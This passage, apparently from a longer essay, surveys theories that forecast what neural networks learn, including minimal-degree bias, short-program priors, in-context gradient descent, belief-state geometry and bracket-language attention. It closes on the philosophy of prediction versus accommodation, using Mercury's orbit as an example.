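The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so this function has three products of degree 1 and one of degree 3. In May 2022, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* hypothesized that training favors low degrees, and tested this on data in which one input never changed. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extended the hypothesis to any set of missing inputs. Their rule predicts that, of all the functions that fit the training data, the network will learn the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest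 degree, with ties broken at the next highest degree, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, so the rule gives a prediction for every unseen input.

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero for every training example, and adding any multiple of it changes nothing the network has seen. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the product of degree 3 and leaves

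½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

If voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, this comes to +1. The rule therefore forecasts that the network will wrongly classify the motion as passed, although two of the three votes are against it.

Abbe and colleagues prove the rule for random features models, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and train only the output weights. With d inputs, a product of k of them needs squared output weights that grow at least as fast as dᵏ. With 15 inputs, a pair therefore needs squared output weights roughly 15 times as large as a single input does, and a triple needs them roughly 15 times as large again. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights, so it finds one without high-degree products when the training data allow it. This resembles the argument from circuit efficiency, but Abbe and colleagues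 calculated the size of the weights instead of measuring it in trained networks. The proof requires the number of inputs to grow while the function depends on only a few of them.

They had no proof for transformers, so they tested the rule on three functions of 15 inputs:

| Right answer | Missing from training | Forecast | Forecast on the missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ | the right answer with its sign reversed |
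| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | −3 instead of 1 |
| Sum of all products of three neighboring inputs, in a circle | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₀x₁x₂ replaced by terms of degree 2 or less | 8 too high |

Averaged over ten runs, the transformers came very close to the forecast in all three cases. Abbe and colleagues included the third function, which stays the same when the circle of inputs is rotated, to test whether networks would tend to learn a solution with the same symmetry. The transformers instead stayed close to the forecast, which lacks that symmetry.

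These are some of the best forecasts in the field. The rule has no constants to adjust, it predicts which wrong answer the network will give, and anyone can invent a new function and work out the forecast before training. But it predicts only the function the network learns, not how the network computes it.

The rule also has exceptions, several of which follow from the theory. If the neurons in a random features model square their inputs, the model fits pairs as easily as single inputs and no longer prefers single inputs. With ReLU, the preference is weaker. Ordinary multilayer networks follow the rule less closely than transformers, and very large learning rates also leave more weight on high-degree terms. The preference may fade when the function depends on many inputs, or when each position in a transformer can attend only to earlier ones.

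### The same numbers in a different code

Most tasks don't come as strings of +1 and −1. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) asked what happens when the inputs are integers. Suppose a network is trained to multiply two numbers, but in every training example at least one of them is 1. Then x₁x₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a lower degree. If the minimal-degree rule held, the network would answer 6 for 3 × 4.

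For random features models with very small random weights, Pushkin and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the lowest possible degree. With weights of the usual size, it often doesn't. In one of their examples, the right answer is always 1, and the first input, x₁, is always 1 during training. The lowest-degree solution is the constant 1, but a model with the activation (1 + x)² learns (2x₁ + 3)/5, which gives 1.4 when x₁ is 2. Transformers sometimes learned the lowest-degree solution and sometimes one of higher degree.

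They could restore the rule for random features models by changing how they encoded the numbers. If each number is a complex root of unity, a point on a circle where multiplying two points adds their angles, the models again learn the solution of lowest degree. The values +1 and −1 are the special case with two points. A forecaster who measures simplicity by degree therefore has to account for how the inputs are encoded, and there is no general rule yet for integers.

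### Longer inputs and short programs

Many of the unseen inputs that matter in practice are longer than anything in the training data. Abbe and colleagues apply their rule to one version of this problem, where a network learns parity, the product of all the entries, from strings with at most r entries equal to −1. A function of degree r fits all those strings, so the network should learn it instead of the full product and fail on strings with more −1s. For 15 inputs and r = 10, that function's squared error is above a million, according to their theorem. In their experiment with an ordinary multilayer network, the coefficient of the full product shrank as they lowered r, and lower-degree coefficients grew.

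*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a more general result. If some inputs always equal 1 during training, the lowest-degree function that fits never uses them, because replacing them with 1 gives a simpler function with the same training answers. Short inputs padded to a fixed length meet this condition. The minimum-degree rule therefore forecasts failure on every task where the extra positions affect the answer.

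That is too pessimistic, since transformers do handle longer inputs on some tasks. In October 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a measure based on programs instead. They started with RASP, a programming language whose instructions Gail Weiss and colleagues had designed to match operations a transformer can carry out. They removed the instructions they thought would be hard for a transformer to learn, and named the result RASP-L. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

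The transformers generalized well to longer inputs on counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols, which all have short programs. They did badly on parity, ordinary addition and copying strings with repeats, which don't have obvious short programs. Researchers already knew that transformers struggled with parity and addition, so part of this is explanation after the fact. Changing the format of addition gave a better test. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order and marking their positions makes a shorter program possible, and transformers trained on that format generalized to longer sums.

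Zhou and colleagues also describe a task for which the two rules give different forecasts, computing the logical AND of a string of bits. If the later bits never vary during training, the minimum-degree rule forecasts that the network will ignore them. The short program checks every bit, and the transformer behaved like that program.

These forecasts depend on a person's skill at writing short programs, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest one. Finding a short program supports a forecast of success, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues reduced this dependence by defining a precise class of functions and proving that an idealized learner will extend them to longer inputs. That learner searches for the simplest transformer that fits the short inputs, which gradient descent may not find.

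### Two grammars for the same sentences

A program-like description can also account for how well each rule fits the data. To turn "the man who is tall has left" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "has", to the front. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary verb would move "is" instead. Both rules give the same result on simple sentences, so the training data can be consistent with both, as they were for the question-forming networks that Li and colleagues examined.

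In 2024, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues gave a Bayesian account of whether a transformer generalizes hierarchically or linearly. They wrote hierarchical grammars, which build phrases inside phrases, and linear ones. A grammar scored higher if it was shorter and if it gave the training sentences a higher probability. The theory forecasts that a transformer will generalize hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar scores best. Across their datasets, the transformers' behavior correlated with the scores.

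The training objective was an exception. Transformers trained to predict each next word consistently generalized hierarchically, but those trained only to produce the output from the input often didn't, even though both had the same sentences. A score based only on the sentences can't explain this difference unless it treats the two objectives as different data. The result also depends on which grammars the researchers wrote, because a shorter linear grammar that they missed could reverse a forecast.

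### One function, many algorithms

Every test so far was about a network's answers. A prior over functions can assign different probabilities to the nesting rule and the equal-count rule for brackets, because the rules disagree on some strings. But the Clock and the Pizza both give the right remainder for all p² pairs, so if a function is defined by its answers, they are the same function and the prior can't distinguish between them.

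The probability of a function adds up everything that computes it:

P(f) = P(algorithm 1) + P(algorithm 2) + …

Calculating P(f) discards the separate terms. Even a perfect estimate for modular addition would not show whether a network adds angles, uses midpoints or looks up each pair in a table. Defining functions by their scores instead of their answers would separate the Clock from the Pizza, but it would also separate two copies of the Clock that use different frequencies. Some different algorithms could still produce the same scores.

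A prior over programs would assign each program its own probability, even when two programs give the same answers. If each extra bit halved the probability, a 20-bit program would be eight times as likely as a 23-bit one. To make such a forecast for a real network, a theorist would need a language in which the short programs are the ones that are easy for that architecture, and a way to decide which program a set of weights is running. The dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms shows how hard it can be to identify the program, even in a small network.

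### Measuring complexity by compression

One way to avoid choosing a language is to use the network's architecture as the language. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) do this by imagining a sender who first describes the network's weights, then sends the data in a code based on the network's predictions. A solution that takes up more of the space of possible weights has a shorter description, because the sender can specify its weights less precisely.

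With n examples, there is no point in specifying the weights more precisely than is needed to bring the error per example down to about 1/n. At that precision, the description of the weights has length λ log n, apart from smaller terms. Singular learning theory adds this same quantity to the loss as a complexity penalty. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source the network can represent exactly, which is unlikely to be true of language.

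Urdshals and colleagues then compared LLC estimates with practical compression in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed each model until its loss had risen by a fixed amount. As expected, models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. With quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

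This is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, and compression provides a separate check on the estimates. It also measures the weights instead of the answers, so in principle it could give different values for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. But it needs a trained network, and a single number for the whole model doesn't identify an algorithm. The paper suggests that a measure of this kind could help predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Testing that would take a separate experiment.

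Some researchers claim much more broadly that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for a short program that explains the data. The ideal version is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that weights every possible program by its length and that no computer can carry out. Supporters point to the Fourier algorithm, and to image networks in which a detector for cars combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. These examples show that trained networks can contain program-like structure, but they all come from networks that had already been reverse-engineered. The hypothesis also doesn't specify a language or explain how gradient descent would find short programs in it. A theorist could test it by fixing a language, calculating the lengths of the Clock and Pizza algorithms for a new architecture, and predicting which one the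 network will learn before anyone trains it.

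## Forecasts derived from the best solution to the task

A forecaster who has no list of candidate programs to rank by length can sometimes work out what an ideal solver of the task would compute, then look for that computation in the trained network. Training rewards low error, and a network with nearly the lowest possible error must give answers similar to the ideal solver's. Whether its features and algorithm are also similar depends on how many other ways the network has of producing those answers.

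### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer does this by carrying out gradient descent on the examples while it processes them.

They tested this mainly on linear regression. Each sequence contains ten examples, each pairing a list of ten numbers with an answer. The answer is a weighted sum of the ten numbers, with hidden weights that change from one sequence to the next. The network must give the answer for an eleventh list.

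An ordinary program could start by guessing that all the hidden weights are zero, then take one step of gradient descent on its squared error over the N examples. Its prediction for a new input x would be

(η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where η is the step size and xᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up.

An attention layer can compute the same formula. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each other position, and uses the strength of each match to weight a value from that position. Standard attention first passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left this function out, which gives linear attention, and wrote down weights by hand:

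1. The keys and the query copy x, so the match is xᵢ · x.
2. The values copy y.
3. The output step multiplies the total by η/N.

(Their full version also covers starting guesses other than zero, and reverses a sign at the end.)

Suppose that each input is a single number, the hidden rule is y = 2x, the new input is 4 and η is 0.2. With three examples, the layer computes:

| Example (x, y) | Match with 4 | Value | Contribution |
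|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.53 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | 4 | 2.13 |
| (3, 6) | 12 | 6 | 4.80 |

The total is 7.47, and the right answer is 8. One step of gradient descent gives the same result, because it moves the guessed weight from 0 to 1.87, and 1.87 × 4 is 7.47.

### Comparing the trained weights

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention from small random weights. They compared it with the hand-written layer on 10,000 new tasks, with η chosen to minimize the hand-written layer's error. The two layers made almost identical predictions, and those predictions changed with the input in almost the same way.

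They also compared the weights directly. A linear attention layer has a free scaling factor, because doubling one product of its matrices and halving the other leaves its output unchanged. After they corrected for this factor, the trained matrices had the same form as the hand-written ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same error as either. When they drew the inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained and hand-written layers got worse by the same amount.

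This is a strong result because the claim was about the algorithm, it had one fitted number, and a trained layer with different matrices would have refuted it. The construction builds on a 2021 result about linear attention by Imanol Schlag and colleagues, and deriving it requires no trained network. But, as with Liu and colleagues' 40% threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the derivation came before the experiment.

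### Why one step is the best this layer can do

The hand-written weights show only that the layer can implement a gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites a later proof by Arvind Mahankali, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma that one such step is the optimal in-context learning algorithm for a single layer of linear attention.

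For the tasks above, a symmetry argument shows roughly why a gradient step from zero is the best solution. If every hidden weight changes sign, so do all the answers. Parts of the layer's output that stay the same when this happens only add error on average. What remains has the form b · (Ax), where b is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples and A is a matrix determined by the layer's weights. The task treats all ten coordinates alike, so swapping coordinates or reversing their signs in A leaves the average error unchanged. The error is also convex in A, so averaging A over all these swaps and reversals can't raise it. The averaged matrix multiplies every coordinate by the same number, as a gradient step from zero does.

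If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, this symmetry no longer holds, and the layer may do better with preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size for each direction.

An optimum is useful for forecasting only if training reaches it. In 2023, Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett proved that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the optimum from suitable starting weights. Both proofs came after the experiments, so they are accommodations.

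The optimum here depends more on the layer than on the task. Ten examples without noise are enough to solve for ten hidden weights exactly, so an ideal solver would make no errors. A calculation for these tasks shows that one gradient step, even with the best step size, leaves about half of the initial squared error. Someone forecasting from the best solution to the task alone would have wrongly expected the layer to solve the equations exactly.

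### Deeper networks and ordinary transformers

The natural forecast for K layers is K steps of gradient descent. Trained networks did better than that, which somewhat surprised von Oswald and colleagues. They then found a variant that fitted, which they call GD++. Before each step, it replaces every input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds all the example inputs and γ is tuned to match the trained network. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that gradient descent can make progress in all directions at a similar rate. With γ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 5 in XXᵀ falls to 1.25, while an eigenvalue of 1 falls only to 0.81.

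For two layers that share the same weights, GD++ matched the trained network almost perfectly, and weights halfway between the two again gave the same error. With five layers that each had their own weights, matching the predictions required tuning ten numbers, and the halfway weights no longer gave the same error. The fit is good, but GD++ is an accommodation of known results, and the evidence from five layers is mostly about outputs.

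Ordinary transformers fit less well. A single softmax head could not match one step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, apparently because one head cancels most of the distortion that softmax introduces in the other, but they still fell short. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations and is standard in transformers, made both the performance and the match worse.

The training data matter too. The first experiments gave the network each x and its y together, whereas text presents items one at a time. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer network with softmax in its first layer seemed to use that layer to copy each pair together, and its error matched one gradient step. It took about ten times as long to train. And when a single layer saw the same small set of tasks over and over, it didn't learn gradient descent; the match became close only with more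 than about 2,000 tasks. (Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers likewise specialized when the training tasks were few.)

None of these experiments used a language model. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that similar mechanisms operate in language models, but expect their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of the process. The hand-written layer adds up its examples, so their order doesn't affect its answer. A language model whose answer depends on the order must be using a different computation or an additional one.

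### The shape of an optimal predictor's beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) forecast the features that a transformer learns. They trained transformers to predict the output of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. To predict as well as possible, an observer who sees only the symbols must keep a probability for every hidden state and update these probabilities after each symbol. Together, these probabilities are the belief state. Let η list the current probabilities, and let entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled to sum to one.

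One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. Name its three hidden states Zero, One and Random, after the symbol that comes next. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts, so the beliefs develop like this:

| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
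| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same chances for the next symbol but differ in what can follow it. If the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the sequence 1, 0, 0 must be followed by 1, because the process was in Zero and has moved to One. The sequence 0, 1, 0 must be followed by 0, because the random bit has just passed. An observer who kept only the chances for the next symbol could not tell the two cases apart.

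Each belief is three numbers that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Only seven beliefs are possible for this process. Another process, Mess3, also has three hidden states, but no symbol reveals the state for certain. The beliefs about its state never settle, and together they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues forecast that a linear map would turn a trained transformer's activations into this fractal.

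The transformer had four layers and 64 activations per position, and it trained on sequences of ten symbols. Linear regression from the final layer's activations to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted to only 20% of the inputs did just as well on held-out data. With the beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal became clear only gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

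These controls show that the pattern isn't an artifact of the regression, but Mess3 is still an easy test. Its transition probabilities imply that the probability of symbol A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of one hidden state, and B and C have the same relation to the other two states. The three symbol probabilities therefore determine the belief exactly. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must contain the beliefs in some form, so the forecast could fail only if the network didn't arrange them linearly.

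A second process makes a better test because many different beliefs about its hidden state give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The process emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its state. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's activations for these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while distances between the next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The network was therefore keeping information that it didn't need for predicting the next symbol.

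That result depended on joining the activations of all the layers, because no single layer contained the whole pattern. Shai and colleagues had a reason to expect the pattern to be missing from the final layer, which needs only the probabilities of the next symbol. But being able to search one layer or all of them makes the forecast easier to confirm. The joined activations also give the regression at least 256 numbers per input string, for at most 2,046 strings, and the shuffling and held-out checks that Shai and colleagues report are for Mess3.

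### Does the network use what a regression finds?

A regression shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. If a network stores its input symbols, any quantity that can be calculated from those symbols can also be calculated from the activations, and some of these quantities may be linear in the activations by accident.

The theory of optimal prediction gives a reason to expect this geometry. A recurrent network carries all its information about the past in its current state, so if it predicts perfectly, that state must distinguish all beliefs that imply different predictions. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks in 2024. A transformer can access earlier symbols directly, so it has less need to store a belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers.

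They also mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It perfectly predicts the process with two random bits, but its activations don't contain the beliefs in linear form. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require linear beliefs, although training tended to produce them.

Researchers could test whether a network uses its beliefs by shifting the activations at one position from one belief to another, along the directions found by the regression, and changing nothing else. If the network updates a stored belief, its predictions at later positions should change as Bayes' rule requires. If it recalculates from the earlier symbols each time, they should hardly change. Shai and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and say they don't know whether the networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. Their evidence supports a forecast about the network's features but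 doesn't establish which algorithm it uses. Von Oswald and colleagues' comparison of weights gives stronger evidence about the algorithm, but it was possible only because a single linear layer has so few parts.

The forecast will also be difficult to scale up. The processes had three to five hidden states. For natural language, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has activations, so a transformer could hold them only in compressed form, and nobody can yet calculate which compressed form to look for.

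### Predicting behavior from the optimal predictor

Some later work uses the ideal observer to forecast what a transformer will do, without making claims about its activations. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) train transformers on families of random sources, with new parameters for every sequence. They then calculate how an observer who knows the family but not the parameters would respond to changes that never happened in training.

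In one family, each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow independent chains. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols, so the pairs no longer behaved independently. An observer who assumes two independent chains can never fully learn the new pattern, and information theory gives the loss that remains however long the sequence is. For one setting, the calculated loss was 2.237 bits per symbol above that of someone who knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal observer's actual loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. In another test, they replaced both chains partway through a sequence and measured an extra loss of 0.350 bits, compared with the calculated 0.345.

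These are good forecasts because sequences like these are so rare in training that a network could handle them quite differently with almost no increase in its training loss. They also specify how badly the transformer will do, which is harder to get right by luck than a prediction that it will succeed.

But the ideal observer is a poor guide to small networks. When the table of pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers ended 0.143 and 0.134 bits above the loss of an observer who knows the source. That is worse than ignoring the pairs altogether, which would give a loss 0.124 bits above it, while the ideal observer would be only 0.038 bits above. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as much data reached 0.040. The calculation gives the best possible result, but not the size of network needed to reach it.

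### Stack-like attention in bracket languages

Bracket languages seemed to offer another clear forecast. These have several types of bracket, so `{()}` is valid and `{(})` isn't, and the network has to predict which bracket can come next. (With one type, as in the contest between the nesting and equal-count rules, a network doesn't have to remember which type is open.) A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one whenever a bracket closes. The top bracket determines which closing bracket may come next.

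A transformer can imitate this if every closing bracket attends to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, observed this pattern in trained networks with two layers and four heads. At the lengths used in training, at least one head always attended to the correct bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task this way if the nesting depth is limited. The first layer counts how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses these depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

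An observation and a proof would have made it reasonable to forecast that other trained transformers would do the same, but the 2020 paper also gave a reason for caution. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also trained a network without a special symbol to mark the start of the string. On strings of 40 to 50 brackets, within the training range, its accuracy was close to perfect, although its attention almost never fitted a stack. On longer strings of 76 to 100 brackets, with two bracket types, its accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 93% for the network with the start symbol. Stack-like attention was associated with generalizing to longer strings, but wasn't necessary for good performance on lengths seen in training.

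Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the forecast more broadly in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings of the kind used in training, but most had no stack-like attention. Changing only the random starting weights often produced a very different attention pattern. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on how they encoded position, compared with 2.85 for patterns chosen at random.

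These figures show that the networks can't all have used the same attention pattern, but they don't show how many used a stack. The comparison with the earlier work is also a little uneven, because Ebrahimi and colleagues required only one of four heads to look like a stack, while Wen and colleagues gave each network a single head.

### Why so many attention patterns work

Wen and colleagues explain the variety with the "balance condition." A closed pair of brackets doesn't affect what may come next, so its two brackets should cancel each other out in the second layer.

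Even completely uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, can satisfy this condition. Suppose that the first layer has worked out the type and depth of each bracket, and that every opening bracket contributes +1 to a counter for its type and depth. The matching closing bracket contributes −1 to the same counter. For the string `{(())`, the second layer adds up:

| Bracket | Contribution |
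|---|---|
| `{` | +1 to curly, depth 1 |
| `(` | +1 to round, depth 2 |
| `(` | +1 to round, depth 3 |
| `)` | −1 to round, depth 3 |
| `)` | −1 to round, depth 2 |

Only the curly bracket at depth 1 is left, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. The later parts of the network can read this from the counters. In a stack-like network, the last bracket would attend only to `{`. Here it attends to everything equally and gets the same answer. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can handle strings of any length, as long as it has a start symbol. (Uniform attention takes averages, and without a start symbol to compare with, a string and two copies of it in a row would look the same.)

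They also prove the converse for a class of two-layer networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. If such a network predicts as well as possible at every length, and every bracket contributes something to the second layer's output, it must satisfy the balance condition. Otherwise, a closed pair would leave a small remainder, and in a string with an unclosed bracket and many copies of that pair, the remainders would add up until they drowned out the information about the unclosed bracket. The condition restricts how much the two brackets of a pair contribute relative to each other, but otherwise leaves the attention pattern largely unconstrained.

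The trained networks satisfied the balance condition only approximately, and those that violated it more did worse on strings about 16 times as long as the training strings. When Wen and colleagues added a penalty for changing a prediction after an irrelevant prefix of closed pairs, the violations fell and accuracy on long strings improved. The condition therefore makes useful predictions about these networks, although it doesn't identify a single algorithm.

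### Possible solutions and selected solutions

Von Oswald et al. and Yao et al. each wrote down weights that solve a task. Each construction proves that a network can carry out a particular algorithm. To forecast that training will produce that algorithm, we also need a reason why training would favor it over the alternatives and a reason to expect gradient descent to reach it.

For a single layer of linear attention, later work showed that the architecture has essentially one best solution and proved that training can reach it. The bracket forecast can't rely on a single best solution, because many attention patterns have equally low error. Yao and colleagues had given a second construction, in which matching brackets cancel over several layers, starting with the innermost. Their proofs couldn't show which of the two a trained network would use, or whether it would use either.

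Restricting a network can reduce the number of solutions it could learn. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it output only the type and depth of each bracket, the average difference between attention patterns fell from above 2 to 0.24. But the patterns still varied with the learning rate and how the first layer encoded its output, and most didn't look like a stack.

The second requirement can fail even when theory completely determines the best predictions. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives a transformer pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden function on 16 symbols. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds a fixed number modulo 16, and otherwise it is a random one-to-one matching. Three pairs that fit the same rotation are enough to raise the probability an ideal observer assigns to a rotation from 50% to 99.5%.

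When the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15 with fixed meanings, the transformer learned to behave much like the ideal observer, with an average error of 0.12 bits in its uncertainty about the next output. In a second version, the symbols changed meaning with every sequence, and a header at the start gave their order. The ideal observer does equally well in both versions, since the header contains the information it needs. The transformer failed completely in the second version, with an average error of 1.28 bits, and enlarging it from 2.8 million to 316 million weights didn't help.

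The transformer could handle changing symbols. It came within 0.01 bits of the ideal in recognizing functions that return the original input when applied twice, which it can check by comparing symbols without doing arithmetic. It also succeeded with rotations when the relabeling stayed the same throughout training. Dalal and colleagues attribute the failure to combining two steps, reading the header and doing modular arithmetic. A network trained only to look up symbols in the header reached 100% accuracy, while one trained on both steps together reached 18.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

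It is hard to tell from this whether training could never find the combined solution or just needed longer. In one run with fixed numbers, the transformer made no visible progress on rotations for 80,000 steps and then improved suddenly. The task with changing symbols may have a longer plateau. Either way, someone who knew only the ideal observer's predictions would have forecast success in both versions of the task.

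## What standard of prediction to demand

For most of the results in the earlier sections, researchers looked inside the trained networks before a theory explained what they found. In many other cases the forecast and the experiment were published together, so outsiders can't tell which came first. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about how much it should count against a theory if the evidence came first. William Whewell argued that a theory can't predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but shouldn't carry much weight with scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was made to fit it afterwards.

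### The case for ignoring dates

A theory either fits a set of data or it doesn't, whichever came first. John Maynard Keynes thought prediction only seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason makes the hypothesis more credible, but a lucky guess is no more credible for having been made before the data were seen.

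Colin Howson illustrates this with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket and puts it back, finds that 30% of the draws are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data support it very well. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies their transformer uses by examining the trained network, and it would be odd to count that against their description of it.

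The urn is an easy case, though, because we already know how drawing tickets works and only one number is unknown. A theory of why training produces an algorithm has many more unknowns.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment, by contrast, suggests that predicting evidence can support a hypothesis more than fitting it afterwards. One person watches 99 coin flips, then lists the results and says the 100th will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, but the second person's prediction of the last flip is much more believable. The chance of guessing all 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person probably has a reliable method.

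In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall replies that Maher's analysis reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivism holds only that it is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody adjusted to fit the data. Many critics of the strong version accept the weak one, so the two sides are closer than Worrall's reply suggests. The weak version is enough reason for someone reading a paper on neural networks to value prediction, because the reader sees the finished theorem but not the versions that failed.

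Forecasts are also useful in practice, and Douglas and Magnus include this instrumental value of prediction in their survey, *State of the field*. A theory that works only on finished networks doesn't help someone who wants to know, before training a network, how it will treat unfamiliar inputs.

### Which facts did the theory need?

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. Lakatos applied this to research programs, in which a core of assumptions stays fixed while researchers adjust the rest to deal with data that don't fit. He called a program progressive if its new versions kept predicting unexpected facts and experiments confirmed some of them.

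Elie Zahar proposed that a fact already known when a theory was proposed could still be novel if it wasn't part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Michael Gardner noticed that Zahar's own example fitted a different idea, now called use-novelty. Jarrett Leplin and others objected that both versions make the strength of the evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking.

Worrall's later work avoids this by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact. His example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands can't count as evidence for the theory, because physicists used them to set its free parameter. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the single-slit pattern with nothing left to adjust,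 so a match there does support it.

Theorists can fit a theory of learned algorithms to some cases if they test it on others. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the constant γ in GD++ to match a trained network, so the match is weak evidence that networks learn GD++ in general. The evidence would be much stronger if the same γ also fitted networks trained with other numbers of examples. Likewise, a theorist may choose a complexity measure because it ranks one known pair of algorithms correctly, as long as the evidence for the theory comes from other pairs.

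### Mercury's orbit

Zahar's example was the drift in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets doesn't fully explain this. By 1915, astronomers put the unexplained part at 45″ ± 5″ per century (″ stands for a second of arc, 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein presented his calculation on 18 November of that year. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate his paper, which gives the drift per orbit, in radians, as

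24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)).

Here a is half the long axis of the orbit, T is the time the planet takes to orbit the Sun, c is the speed of light, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million km, T is 88 days and e is 0.206. The formula gives 0.103″ per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43″ per century. Astronomers and physicists had measured all four quantities for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

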